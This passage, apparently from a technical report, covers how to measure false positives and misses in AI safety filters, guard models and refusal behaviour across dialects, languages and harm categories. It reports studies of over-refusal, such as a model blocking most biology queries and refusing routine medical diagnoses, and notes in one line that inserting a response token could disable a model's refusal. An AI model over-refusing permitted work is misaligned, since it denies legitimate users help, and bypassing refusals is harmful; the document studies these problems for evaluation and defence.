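Borkan and colleagues designed their threshold-free measures to detect bias between groups. Their groups are the people a comment mentions, such as gay people or Muslims, and not the people who write it, but the same measures work for writers. They compare a group with the rest of the data, which they call the background, in four ways:

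- Subgroup AUC is the chance that a harmful comment from the group outscores a harmless comment from the group.
- Background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC is the chance that a harmful background comment outscores a harmless one from the group. A low value means that false positives in the group are likely.
- Background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC is the chance that a harmful comment from the group outscores a harmless background comment. A low value means that misses in the group are likely.
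- The average equality gap compares comments of the same kind. For harmless comments, it is one half minus the chance that a background comment outscores one from the group. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither tends to score higher.

In the invented classifier, the second group's subgroup AUC is 0.961, compared with 0.983 for the first group, which serves as the background. The measure for detecting false positives is also 0.961, the measure for detecting misses is 0.983, and the average equality gap for harmless requests is 0.138. These values correctly show that the problem is in the scores of harmless requests. But they don't change with the threshold, even though the filter flags 31% of the second group's harmless requests at threshold 1 and 0.6% at threshold 3.

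An average equality gap of zero guarantees equal rates at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one in use. If the second group's harmless scores have the same mean as the first group's but a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the average equality gap is zero. At threshold 3, the filter still flags 2.3% of the second group's harmless requests and 0.13% of the first group's, a ratio of 17. Borkan and colleagues give a similar example, with scores spread more widely around the same mean, in which none of their measures detects bias.

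The measures can also give conflicting results for a real classifier. Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on simple sentences built from templates. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the AUC used to detect false positives improved from 0.43 to 0.91. The average equality gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so a harmless sentence with this word still outscored 95% of other harmless sentences. A filter with a high threshold might therefore have stopped flagging harmless sentences with this word, while one with a low threshold would still flag them far more often than other harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that results will differ by threshold and leave the choice of a threshold that minimises bias to later work.

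Tasawong and colleagues provide a newer example with prompts that touch on taboos in Southeast Asia. When translators put the prompts into regional languages, ShieldGemma 9B's F1 fell from 0.454 to 0.368 and its false positive rate fell from 9.6% to 3.1%. Both fell in six of the seven countries, so the filter must have caught fewer harmful prompts there. Yet the area under its precision-recall curve rose slightly, from 0.522 to 0.544, and by that measure the filter works at least as well for speakers of those languages as for English speakers.

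The ranking of models can also change with the metric. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) trained three older language models to detect toxic comments and compared their results across racial groups. BERT had the smallest difference in recall, 1.7 percentage points, but the largest difference in AUC, 0.048. An operator therefore still needs each group's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use.

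### Filters across dialects of English

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets that another model had labeled as African American English and 10,000 it had labeled as standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, respectively. At every threshold except the extremes, the classifier flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets, and Ghimire concludes that no threshold is fair. Ghimire calls these shares false positive rates, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Part of the gap could come from a difference in how many tweets in each set were abusive.

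Comparing the same content in different dialects avoids that problem. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied filters for prompts to image generators. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five other dialects. The table gives some of the results for two filters at their default thresholds. The last column gives d′, the distance between the harmful and harmless distributions, calculated from the two error rates.

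| Filter | Dialect | False positive rate | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 1.58 |
| NSFW-T | African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 1.64 |
| NSFW-T | Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 0.87 |
| LatentGuard | Standard American | 3.8% | 37.3% | 1.45 |
| LatentGuard | African American | 8.1% | 52.4% | 1.46 |

For African American English, both filters flag more harmless prompts and more harmful ones, and d′ hardly changes. The effect is the same as if the operator had lowered the threshold for that dialect alone. For Chicano English, NSFW-T gets worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so changing the threshold could reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. This reading assumes that the scores follow normal curves of equal width.

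The direction of the effect also varies. NSFW-T flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts in Jamaican English, about half its rate for standard English. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in most of the dialects, with recall falling from 30.0% in standard English to 25.4% in Jamaican English. Its false positive rate hardly changed, but it flagged only five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English. At such a strict threshold, a difference in false positives between groups would be hard to detect even if their scores differed greatly.

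To check that the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts. They added enough that each prompt differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, according to a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points.

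No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, which matters most for the largest result. By the same model's measure, the harmless Chicano prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, the lowest of any dialect and only slightly above the 0.56 average between two different harmless prompts in the same category. Kim and colleagues also translated all the dialect prompts back into standard English and found little change in toxicity or meaning, which makes it less likely that the rewriting added anything harmful. Their figures are still better evidence about imitations of a dialect than about what its speakers write.

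### Guard models across languages

Switching from English to another language can move a filter's operating point much further. On the prompts about taboos, Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 flagged an average of 9.7% of harmless prompts in English and 44.4% after translation. The increase varied widely by language. The rate rose from 11.0% to 90.2% for Tamil and from 6.4% to 16.4% for Vietnamese. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged fewer harmless prompts after translation, down from 0.7% to 0.1%, but its F1 also fell, from 0.149 to 0.024. The benchmark counts a prompt as harmless if its annotators could not agree on a label, so some of these false positives are prompts that some annotators considered harmful.

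Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error for five systems in eleven languages. Their harmless texts were deliberately difficult, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. Their harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The table shows four of the languages for two guard models. Qwen3Guard flags a text when it outputs "unsafe", and PolyGuard when it outputs a probability of at least 0.5.

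| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

These models miss more hate in Hindi than in any other language tested, but their false positive rate is also lowest in Hindi, so a report that gave only false positive rates would make Hindi look like the language they handle best. A simple list of offensive words had an even lower false positive rate in Hindi, 0%, because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the test text and matched nothing. PolyGuard has higher false positive and false negative rates in Arabic than in English, and a single change of threshold can reduce only one of the two.

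The false positive rates would be lower in ordinary traffic, and both models' makers built them to screen requests to chatbots rather than to detect hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest, since two of them founded a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour and the third advises it. But the company does not sell any of the models tested, and the test texts and results are public.

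Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst languages' measured error rates. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The measured gap averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 with 400. A standard bootstrap, which recomputes the gap on many resamples of the data, does not correct this, because the largest rate minus the smallest can never be negative. The resulting interval never included zero when the true gap was zero.

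They recommend working out how large a gap chance would produce. The tester shuffles the outcomes among the languages many times, keeping the number of cases in each language fixed, and records the gap each time. If many cases come from one template, the tester shuffles whole templates, because cases from the same template are not independent. By this method, chance would give Qwen3Guard 8B a gap of 23.5 points in missed hate, and the measured gap was 68.6. For false positives, chance would give a gap of 11.6 points, and the measured gap was 11.2, so the test does not show a difference between languages in false positives.

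In the same simulations, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language for the same chance. A tester needs that many harmless cases to compare false positives and the same number of harmful cases to compare misses.

### Setting a separate threshold for each group

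An operator can equalise false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. For a 1% false positive rate in both groups, the invented classifier needs a threshold of 2.33 for the first group and 2.83 for the second. Recall is then 75% for the first group and 57% for the second, because the higher threshold also lets through more of the second group's harmful requests. If those requests harm other members of the group, for example by harassing them, the people the change was meant to help lose protection.

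Equalised odds is a stricter standard that requires the same false positive rate and the same recall in every group. Setting a separate threshold for each of two groups can achieve this only if their ROC curves pass through the same point. If the second group's harmful scores were also higher by 0.5, a threshold higher by 0.5 would equalise both rates exactly. African American English in Kim and colleagues' test looks like such a case.

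Otherwise the operator has to make decisions for the better-served group less accurate. In the invented example, the operator could lower the first group's threshold to 2.2 and ignore 28% of its flags at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 1% and recall of 57%, but only because the operator misses more harmful requests in the first group. Nobody in the second group benefits.

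Jung and colleagues gave detectors of AI-written text a separate threshold for each of 60 groups of texts, defined by length, writing style, formality and sentiment. Their procedure starts every group's threshold at 0.5 and moves it in the direction that improves accuracy and F1 within the group. It stops when the groups are accurate enough and the differences between them are small enough. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the procedure reduced the difference between groups, averaged over five measures of fairness, from 0.887 to 0.613, while accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.4%.

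The remaining difference is large. The detectors were also not very accurate to begin with, given that half the texts were AI-written and guessing would be right half the time. The 4,779 test texts come to only about 80 per group. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues show that groups this small can differ a great deal by chance, and that thresholds fitted to them may not suit new texts.

### Meta's regional thresholds in 2023

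After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta, which owns Instagram, made its automatic filters for hostile comments stricter in some places than others. Meta normally acted on a comment when its system gave at least 80% certainty that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across the region and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the change in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), and the figures come from Ynetnews' summary of that report, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, gives the same figures and lists the region as Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

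The thresholds therefore depended on territory, not language. The threshold was 40% for an Arabic comment from Egypt or a Hebrew comment from Israel, but 25% for an Arabic comment from the Palestinian territories.

If the scores were calibrated, the cost rule implies that an 80% threshold treats wrongly suppressing a harmless comment as four times as bad as missing a harmful one. A 40% threshold treats it as two-thirds as bad, and a 25% threshold as a third as bad. On that assumption, Meta in effect gave wrongly suppressed comments from Palestinians half the weight it gave those from their neighbours. But the scores may well not have been calibrated. The Journal reports that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. None of the three accounts gives an error rate for any territory, so we cannot tell from them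 how many harmless comments Meta suppressed.

According to Ynetnews, Meta's spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. This is also a goal of equality, but it equalises the amount of harmful material that remains. Suppose the invented classifier runs at threshold 2 in a region where one comment in a thousand is harmful. To leave the same number of harmful comments online in a region where two in a thousand are harmful, it would need a threshold of 1.59. The false positive rate would rise from 2.3% to 5.6%, so what others in their region wrote would make people who had written nothing harmful more than twice as likely to lose a comment.

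### Objections to separate thresholds and the replies

The main moral objection to separate thresholds is that they treat like cases differently. If scores are calibrated within each group, two requests with a score of 0.3 are equally likely to be harmful, and separate thresholds can block one and allow the other because of who sent it. Defenders reply that a single threshold also distributes errors unequally, and an operator who has measured this cannot call the inequality accidental. A harmless user cares about the chance of being wrongly blocked, not about how the filter treats equally suspicious requests from other groups.

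When groups differ in the share of their requests that are harmful, no choice of thresholds satisfies every reasonable standard. Suppose harmful requests have the same score distribution in two groups, and so do harmless ones, so that threshold 2 gives both groups a false positive rate of 2.3% and recall of 84%. If 0.1% of one group's requests are harmful and 1% of the other's, precision is 3.6% in the first group and 27% in the second. A reviewer would be right to take a flag more seriously in the second group, even though the error rates are equal. The operator has to decide which measure to equalize. False positive rates seem the better choice when a flag blocks a request outright, and precision when a flag starts an investigation of a person.

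The law can also forbid separate thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on job tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 almost never allows an organisation to treat someone worse because of their race, but it allows a uniform rule that disadvantages one race if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. So a single threshold is often easier to defend in court than separate ones. Legislators did not write these laws with AI filters in mind, and neither law lists language as a protected characteristic, although language can be a proxy for race or national origin.

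That makes the case for separate thresholds by language stronger than the case for thresholds by race. A filter can read the language from the text without knowing anything else about the user, and its scores may not mean the same thing in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested one toxicity classifier whose typical score on harmless texts was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 for both would pass a typical harmless text in French and flag one in Portuguese, and adjusting the threshold for each language corrects for that difference. The correction helps only if the classifier can rank harmful texts above harmless ones in that language. This classifier barely could in any of the eleven languages, and PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, close to guessing.

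Setting thresholds by dialect or ethnicity also requires the operator to record or guess each user's group, which intrudes on privacy and adds errors of its own. If the filter is more lenient towards one dialect, people can exploit this by writing harmful requests in that dialect or having a chatbot rewrite them in it.

Retraining the classifier can avoid these difficulties. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard American English, its false positive rate in other dialects differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training data was in the other dialects, the difference was about 0.1 points. The same machine rewriting produced the dialect text for both training and testing, and the filter classified almost all of it correctly, so real speech would probably be harder to classify. But the retrained filter needs only one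 threshold, and the operator does not have to know who is writing.

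## Measuring error rates for different kinds of harm

A filter can treat every group of users alike and still miss most of one kind of harm, because scores for different harms can follow different distributions. If a classifier's training data contained many examples of fraud and few of chemical weapons, requests about chemical weapons will tend to score lower, and the filter will miss more of them. Scores for harmless requests also vary by subject. A student's question about a toxic gas looks more like a harmful request than a question about a recipe, so it is more likely to reach the threshold.

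Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests that the invented classifier receives are about chemistry, as are 1% of the harmless ones. Harmful chemistry requests have a mean score of 1.5 instead of 3, and harmless chemistry requests have a mean of 1 instead of 0. The table shows the results at a threshold of 2.

| Subject | Harmful requests | Recall | Harmless requests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
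| Chemistry | 50 | 30.9% | 9,990 | 15.9% |
| Everything else | 950 | 84.1% | 989,010 | 2.3% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 81.5% | 999,000 | 2.4% |

The averages in the last row don't reveal the problem because chemistry makes up so little of either total. Even if the filter missed every harmful chemistry request, overall recall would fall only to 79.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise recall in chemistry to 84%, but the filter would flag 69% of harmless chemistry requests and 31% of other harmless requests.

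A tester can measure recall for each kind of harm by sorting the harmful examples into categories. Measuring false positive rates takes more work because harmless requests have no category of harm, so the tester has to collect harmless requests on the subject of each harm. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless texts from one source, so their benchmark gives recall for eight kinds of harm but no matching false positive rates. Ovalle and colleagues also break down only recall by kind of harm.

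### Recall by category in current guard models

Iris Content Guard gives each request 14 scores, one per category of harm, and flags the request if the highest score reaches the threshold. Its overall recall is 78.6% at the 5% false positive limit, and the table shows recall for some of the categories. The table also shows how many requests the filter would have caught using only the score for the request's own category, and the filter's recall on harmful answers, which have a separate threshold.

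| Category | Harmful requests tested | Requests caught | Caught by own category's score | Answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 157 | 61.1% | 59.2% | 91.7% |
| Non-sexual harm to children | 90 | 73.3% | 68.9% | 94.9% |
| Illegal activities | 110 | 76.4% | 66.4% | 90.0% |
| Biological weapons | 130 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Sexual content | 96 | 86.5% | 74.0% | 98.1% |
| Coercive control | 120 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
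| All 14 categories | 1,479 | 78.6% | 75.3% | 93.2% |

Chance cannot explain the low figure for chemical weapons. If the true recall were 78.6% in every category, a result of 61.1% on 157 requests would be more than five standard errors below that. But the chemical weapons requests may be harder than those in other categories. The test set includes grey-area requests as well as obvious ones, and none of the other models caught more than 65.6% of the chemical weapons requests. Recall by category therefore depends on the test questions as well as the filter. The filter also caught 91.7% of harmful answers about chemical weapons, so an operator who also screens answers is less exposed than the request figure suggests.

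Recall varied widely by category across the 14 guard models that Harsh and colleagues tested. Llama Guard caught 80.7% of violent content and 12.1% of profanity, while EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier, caught 18.6% of violent content and 92.3% of profanity. On average, the models caught 78% of suicide and self-harm content but only 43% of threats. Some of the difference between categories may come from the labels and the style of the texts, because most of the violent and self-harm examples came from a set labelled by people, while the profanity and threats came mainly from one labelled by an automatic toxicity score.

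Another cause is that a guard's policy may not cover a harm at all. Meta's policy for Llama Guard has no category for profanity, while the policy for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard does, and that guard caught 85.0% of it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on about 200 items from each of several safety benchmarks. Each guard flagged less harmless content than the average general-purpose model. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items, including most of those from a benchmark with 14 types. If a guard's score does not track a harm, lowering the threshold mostly adds false positives.

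### False positives in chemistry and biology

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, for which they trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

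In a sample of 5,000 real conversations on Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, they blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times that increase. The way the researchers set the thresholds helps explain the gap. They chose the pair of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers, that caught the most attempts to get round the safeguards while staying within three limits on false positives. The limits applied to single questions from everyday chats, longer everyday chats, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. None applied to chemistry in particular, so false positives could concentrate there without breaking a limit.

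Sharma and colleagues also compared classifiers of different sizes, each set to catch 20% of attacks. The larger ones generally had lower false positive rates on both sets of chemistry questions. Because every classifier caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones could not have achieved this simply by flagging less of everything. The researchers concluded that the errors on hard questions reflect the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, which scaling can improve. But their complete system blocked 95% of attacks, and false positives may not fall with size in the same way at a threshold strict enough to catch that many.

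More capable models still have this problem, partly because their developers have chosen to block more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused to diagnose standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and to answer medical exam questions on anatomy and physiology. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic reports, which is under 5% of sessions. Both findings can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with medicine, but a doctor who relied on the average would badly underestimate how often the model refuses medical questions.

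A high false positive rate within a subject can also mean that the filter detects the subject instead of the harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI models 107 biology tasks, some routine research and some written to represent threats. When asked directly, models refused the legitimate research more often than the threats. Models that refused more of the research also refused more of the threats, and most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. The tasks were hard to tell apart by design, since a routine task and a threat could both involve help with the same common laboratory technique.

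Results averaged over all traffic can make a poor filter look excellent. Suppose a filter blocks every request about biology and nothing else, and biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic. Its recall on biological threats is 100% and its false positive rate is 1%, although it cannot distinguish requests about weapons from requests about vaccines. Only a separate test on harmless biology requests, where its false positive rate is 100%, would reveal this.

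### Harm that an instruction only implies

Error rates also depend on how openly a request states its purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested this with models that control robots. These models turn an instruction and a camera image into movements and cannot refuse, so a separate guard has to catch harmful instructions. The instructions asked a simulated robot for ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, for 51 harmful reasons. The instruction for each reason came in four versions. Level 1 implied the harm, level 2 stated it as a fact, level 3 announced the speaker's intention to cause it, and the control gave a harmless reason instead.

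Karne and Balaji first set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. The guards then flagged 92% to 98% of level 3 instructions but at most 6% of level 1 instructions. Because thresholds based on chatbot prompts may not suit robots, Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset. The table shows how often the robot then completed a level 1 task without a flag in 175 simulated runs. Each column has a different limit on the share of the 71 harmless instructions that could be flagged, from one instruction to seven.

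| Guard | 1.4% flagged | 2.8% flagged | 5.6% flagged | 9.9% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 58% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 90% | 61% | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 81% | 73% | 50% | 36% |

At the strictest setting, the guards let through 58% to 90% of the runs with implied harm, but no more than 3% of those with openly stated harm. A test using only blunt instructions would therefore have found almost no misses at that threshold. At level 2, the share let through ranged from 19% for Llama Guard 3 to 85% for loose Qwen3Guard.

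Two human annotators recognised harmful intent in 82% of level 1 instructions. Karne and Balaji compare this with the 6% or less that the guards caught at the original threshold and conclude that most of the gap is a failure of the guards. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the controls, while the guards at that threshold flagged none of them. At its loosest setting in the table, WildGuard flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about the same share as the annotators, and let through 13% of level 1 runs, compared with the 18% of level 1 instructions that the annotators missed. The threshold therefore accounts for much of the gap for WildGuard, but not for Llama Guard 3, which still let through 62% of level 1 runs.

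Because there are only 71 harmless instructions, one or two of them determine each threshold. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for WildGuard's 58% runs from 25% to 75%. The false positive rates may also differ on other harmless instructions. At the threshold where it flagged 9.9% of the 71 instructions, loose Qwen3Guard flagged 13 of the 51 controls, or 25%.

### Thresholds set on one kind of harmless prompt

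Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, show how much a result can depend on the harmless examples used to set the threshold. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in 15 open models. In 236 of the harmless test prompts, a word or two made an innocent request sound alarming, as in a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The other 300 were innocent requests written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules.

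They compared each probe with the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts each caught. The table shows the median difference in recall, in percentage points, for one probe trained on 4,000 prompts and for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. A positive number means the probe or Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than the model refused.

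| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming-sounding | +47.1 | +3.1 |
| Jailbreak-style | −7.9 | +6.4 |
| Both kinds | −2.0 | +6.8 |

At that threshold, the probe raised far fewer false alarms than the model on harmless prompts that sound alarming, but it flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the model refused only 4% of them. A test that used only the alarming-sounding prompts would therefore make the probe look far better than the model's own judgment.

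The probe's training data probably explains part of this. Its harmless examples came largely from benchmarks of alarming-sounding requests, so it learned to give such requests low scores. A low threshold was then enough to keep false alarms on them rare, and jailbreak-style prompts scored high enough to cross it. The training data cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on the same prompts but using a standard numerical representation of their text gained only 3.4 points at its alarming-prompt threshold.

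Using both kinds of prompt to set the threshold reduces this problem, but the threshold then depends on the proportion of each kind. A tester should therefore report the false positive rate for each kind separately. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model determined the threshold for both kinds together. A language model wrote the alarming prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. These limits matter for small differences, but not for one as large as that between 59% and 4%.

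### One threshold or one for each category

A filter that scores each category of harm separately can also have a separate threshold for each, and flag a request if any score reaches its threshold. Ovalle and colleagues used the same threshold for all 14 scores in their tests, but they suggest teams can set different thresholds and review procedures for different harms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, advises customers to give more weight to recall on the harms in their own field than to overall F1. But its results are averages over datasets, so customers can't use them to tell which guard is best for a particular harm.

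To set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, someone has to decide how bad each one is, so that worse harms get lower thresholds. Anyone who uses a single threshold with calibrated scores is still making that decision, because they are treating a missed insult and a missed request for a biological weapon as equally bad.

Developers often set the threshold themselves. Anthropic blocked most biology queries because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users. A developer usually knows more than its customers about what its model could help someone do, which is a good reason for it to set the threshold for catastrophic harms. But the biologists and doctors whose legitimate queries are blocked have no say in where it is set. For harms such as profanity, the operator of a service knows its users better than the developer does, and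 a children's game and a tool for novelists could reasonably use different thresholds.

The best choice of model depends on how common a harm is, as well as how serious it is. Hu calculated which of the general-purpose models would have the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms at different base rates. With both errors weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B was best when up to 10% of content was harmful, because it flagged only 10% of harmless content, although it missed 54% of harmful content. At 25% and above, Qwen2.5-32B was best. But when 10% or less of content is harmful, using no filter would produce even fewer errors than OLMo. For a rare harm, a model's default decisions may therefore be worse than no filter unless misses are weighted much more heavily than false alarms.

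False alarms also add up across categories. If each of k categories flags a share f of harmless requests, the filter as a whole flags at least f and at most kf. If the categories make their errors independently, the total is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a classifier checks for 14 categories of harm with a 1% false positive rate in each, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags 13.1% of harmless inputs. An operator who wants to keep that total to 5%, however the errors overlap, can allow each category a false positive rate of only about 0.36%. If the operator instead sets one threshold on the highest of the 14 scores, the tester can measure the total directly.

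Because categories overlap, changing the threshold for one can affect recall in another. Iris caught 84 of 110 requests about illegal activities, but the score for illegal activities reached the threshold in only 73 of them. Iris caught the other 11 through scores for other categories, such as fraud. An operator who raised the fraud threshold to save reviewers' time could start missing requests about other illegal activities. After changing any threshold, the operator needs to test all the categories together.

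Each category also needs its own examples. With a budget of 0.36% per category, conformal calibration needs at least 279 harmless examples before it can flag anything. With a total budget of 1%, it needs 1,399. The same harmless sample can serve every category if it includes enough requests on each subject. Harmful examples are harder to share, and measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 of them in each category. Ovalle and colleagues had 87 to 157 harmful requests and 48 to 120 harmful answers per category. Iris caught all 75 harmful answers about fraud, but its true miss rate could be as high as 3.9%, by the same calculation as for small groups of users.

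Even with enough examples, separate thresholds cannot make up for a weak score. Suppose a filter has two independent scores, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests. The first kind of harmful request has a mean of 3 on its score, and the second kind has a mean of 1.5 on its own. A threshold of 2.33 on both scores gives a total false positive rate of 2% and catches 75% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The operator could keep the same total but let nearly all the false positives come from the second score, by lowering its threshold to 2.07 and raising the other to 3.09. Recall on the second kind would rise only to 28%, while recall on the first would fall to 46%. If the two harms are equally common, this is worthwhile only if missing the second kind is more than 3.6 times as bad as missing the first.

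## Measuring refusal and abstention

A model doesn't show a score when it refuses a request, so a tester has to infer its cutoff from how often it refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

### Why refusal rates have to come in pairs

Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 2%. A is the safer model if judged only on harmful prompts. The signal detection formulas give A a d′ of 2.85 and a c of −0.90, and B a d′ of 3.70 and a c of 0.20. B is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and A refuses more harmful prompts only because its cutoff is lower. If B's developer lowered its cutoff until it also refused 99% of harmful prompts, it would refuse about 8.5% of harmless ones, compared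 with A's 30%. As before, this assumes normal curves of equal width.

The calculation fails when a model refuses every harmful prompt, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. A model that refuses all of 100 prompts then has a rate of 100.5/101 and a z of 2.58, but one that refuses all of 1,000 has a z of 3.29. The inferred d′ therefore depends on the size of the test, so it is better to add harder prompts until the model fails to refuse some.

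In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) show how little we can learn from a refusal rate on harmful prompts. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different data and tested them on 1,379 queries from the CoCoNot dataset. A model should decline 1,000 of these queries and answer the other 379, which resemble the first group but are harmless. The table gives the share of unsafe requests and the share of the 379 answerable queries that each version refused.

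| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Answerable queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Plus refusals and answered near-misses | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a refusal token for each category | 99.2% | 11.6% |

The last three versions refuse unsafe requests at the same rate, but their over-refusal rates range from 11.6% to 31.8%. A different cutoff alone could not produce this, since moving it would have changed both rates. Each pair of rates only approximates an operating point, because unsafe requests are just one of five categories the model should decline, which also include incomplete questions and questions it lacks the information to answer, and not all of the 379 answerable queries resemble unsafe requests.

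*BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusals of threats and of legitimate research rose together. A developer who reported only the refusal rate for threats could therefore present a general tendency to refuse biology questions as an improvement in safety.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Jain and colleagues used another language model to label the answers and checked 150 of its labels by hand. Thirteen were wrong, and 12 of those were for hedged responses that the model labelled as answers but the dataset's rules count as refusals. On that sample, the automatic labels understated the refusal rate by about eight percentage points. This kind of error makes a comparison between two models unreliable if one hedges more than the other.

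### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues also built a model whose refusal threshold an operator can adjust. In the training data, they put a special refusal token at the start of each refusal and a response token at the start of each answer. (A token is a unit of text that the model produces in one step.) At the start of every reply, the trained model assigns a probability to each of these two tokens. If the refusal token's probability is above the operator's threshold, the model produces that token and usually goes on to refuse.

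When the researchers varied the threshold, they obtained something like a classifier's ROC curve, with lower thresholds producing more correct refusals but also more over-refusals. Without a threshold, the model samples the token according to its probability, and the version with a single refusal token refused 13.3% of answerable queries (about 50). With a threshold of 0.1, it refused 22.8% (about 86). Refusals of unsafe requests rose only from 99.5% to 100%, but refusals of incomplete questions rose from 90.7% to 95.0%.

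The change barely affects F1, which falls from 0.940 to 0.938. Nearly three-quarters of the test queries should be refused, so F1 gives little weight to over-refusal, and a model that refused every query would still score 0.84.

The threshold controls which token the model produces, but the reply does not always match the token. The model still refused 46 of the 323 times it produced the response token. In a second experiment, on questions about events the model could not know of, no threshold brought over-refusal below about 35%, because the general chat data had already taught the model to refuse some of those queries. An operator who wants a given over-refusal rate therefore has to measure how often the replies refuse. The operator must also stop users from inserting the response token, which would let them switch off the refusal.

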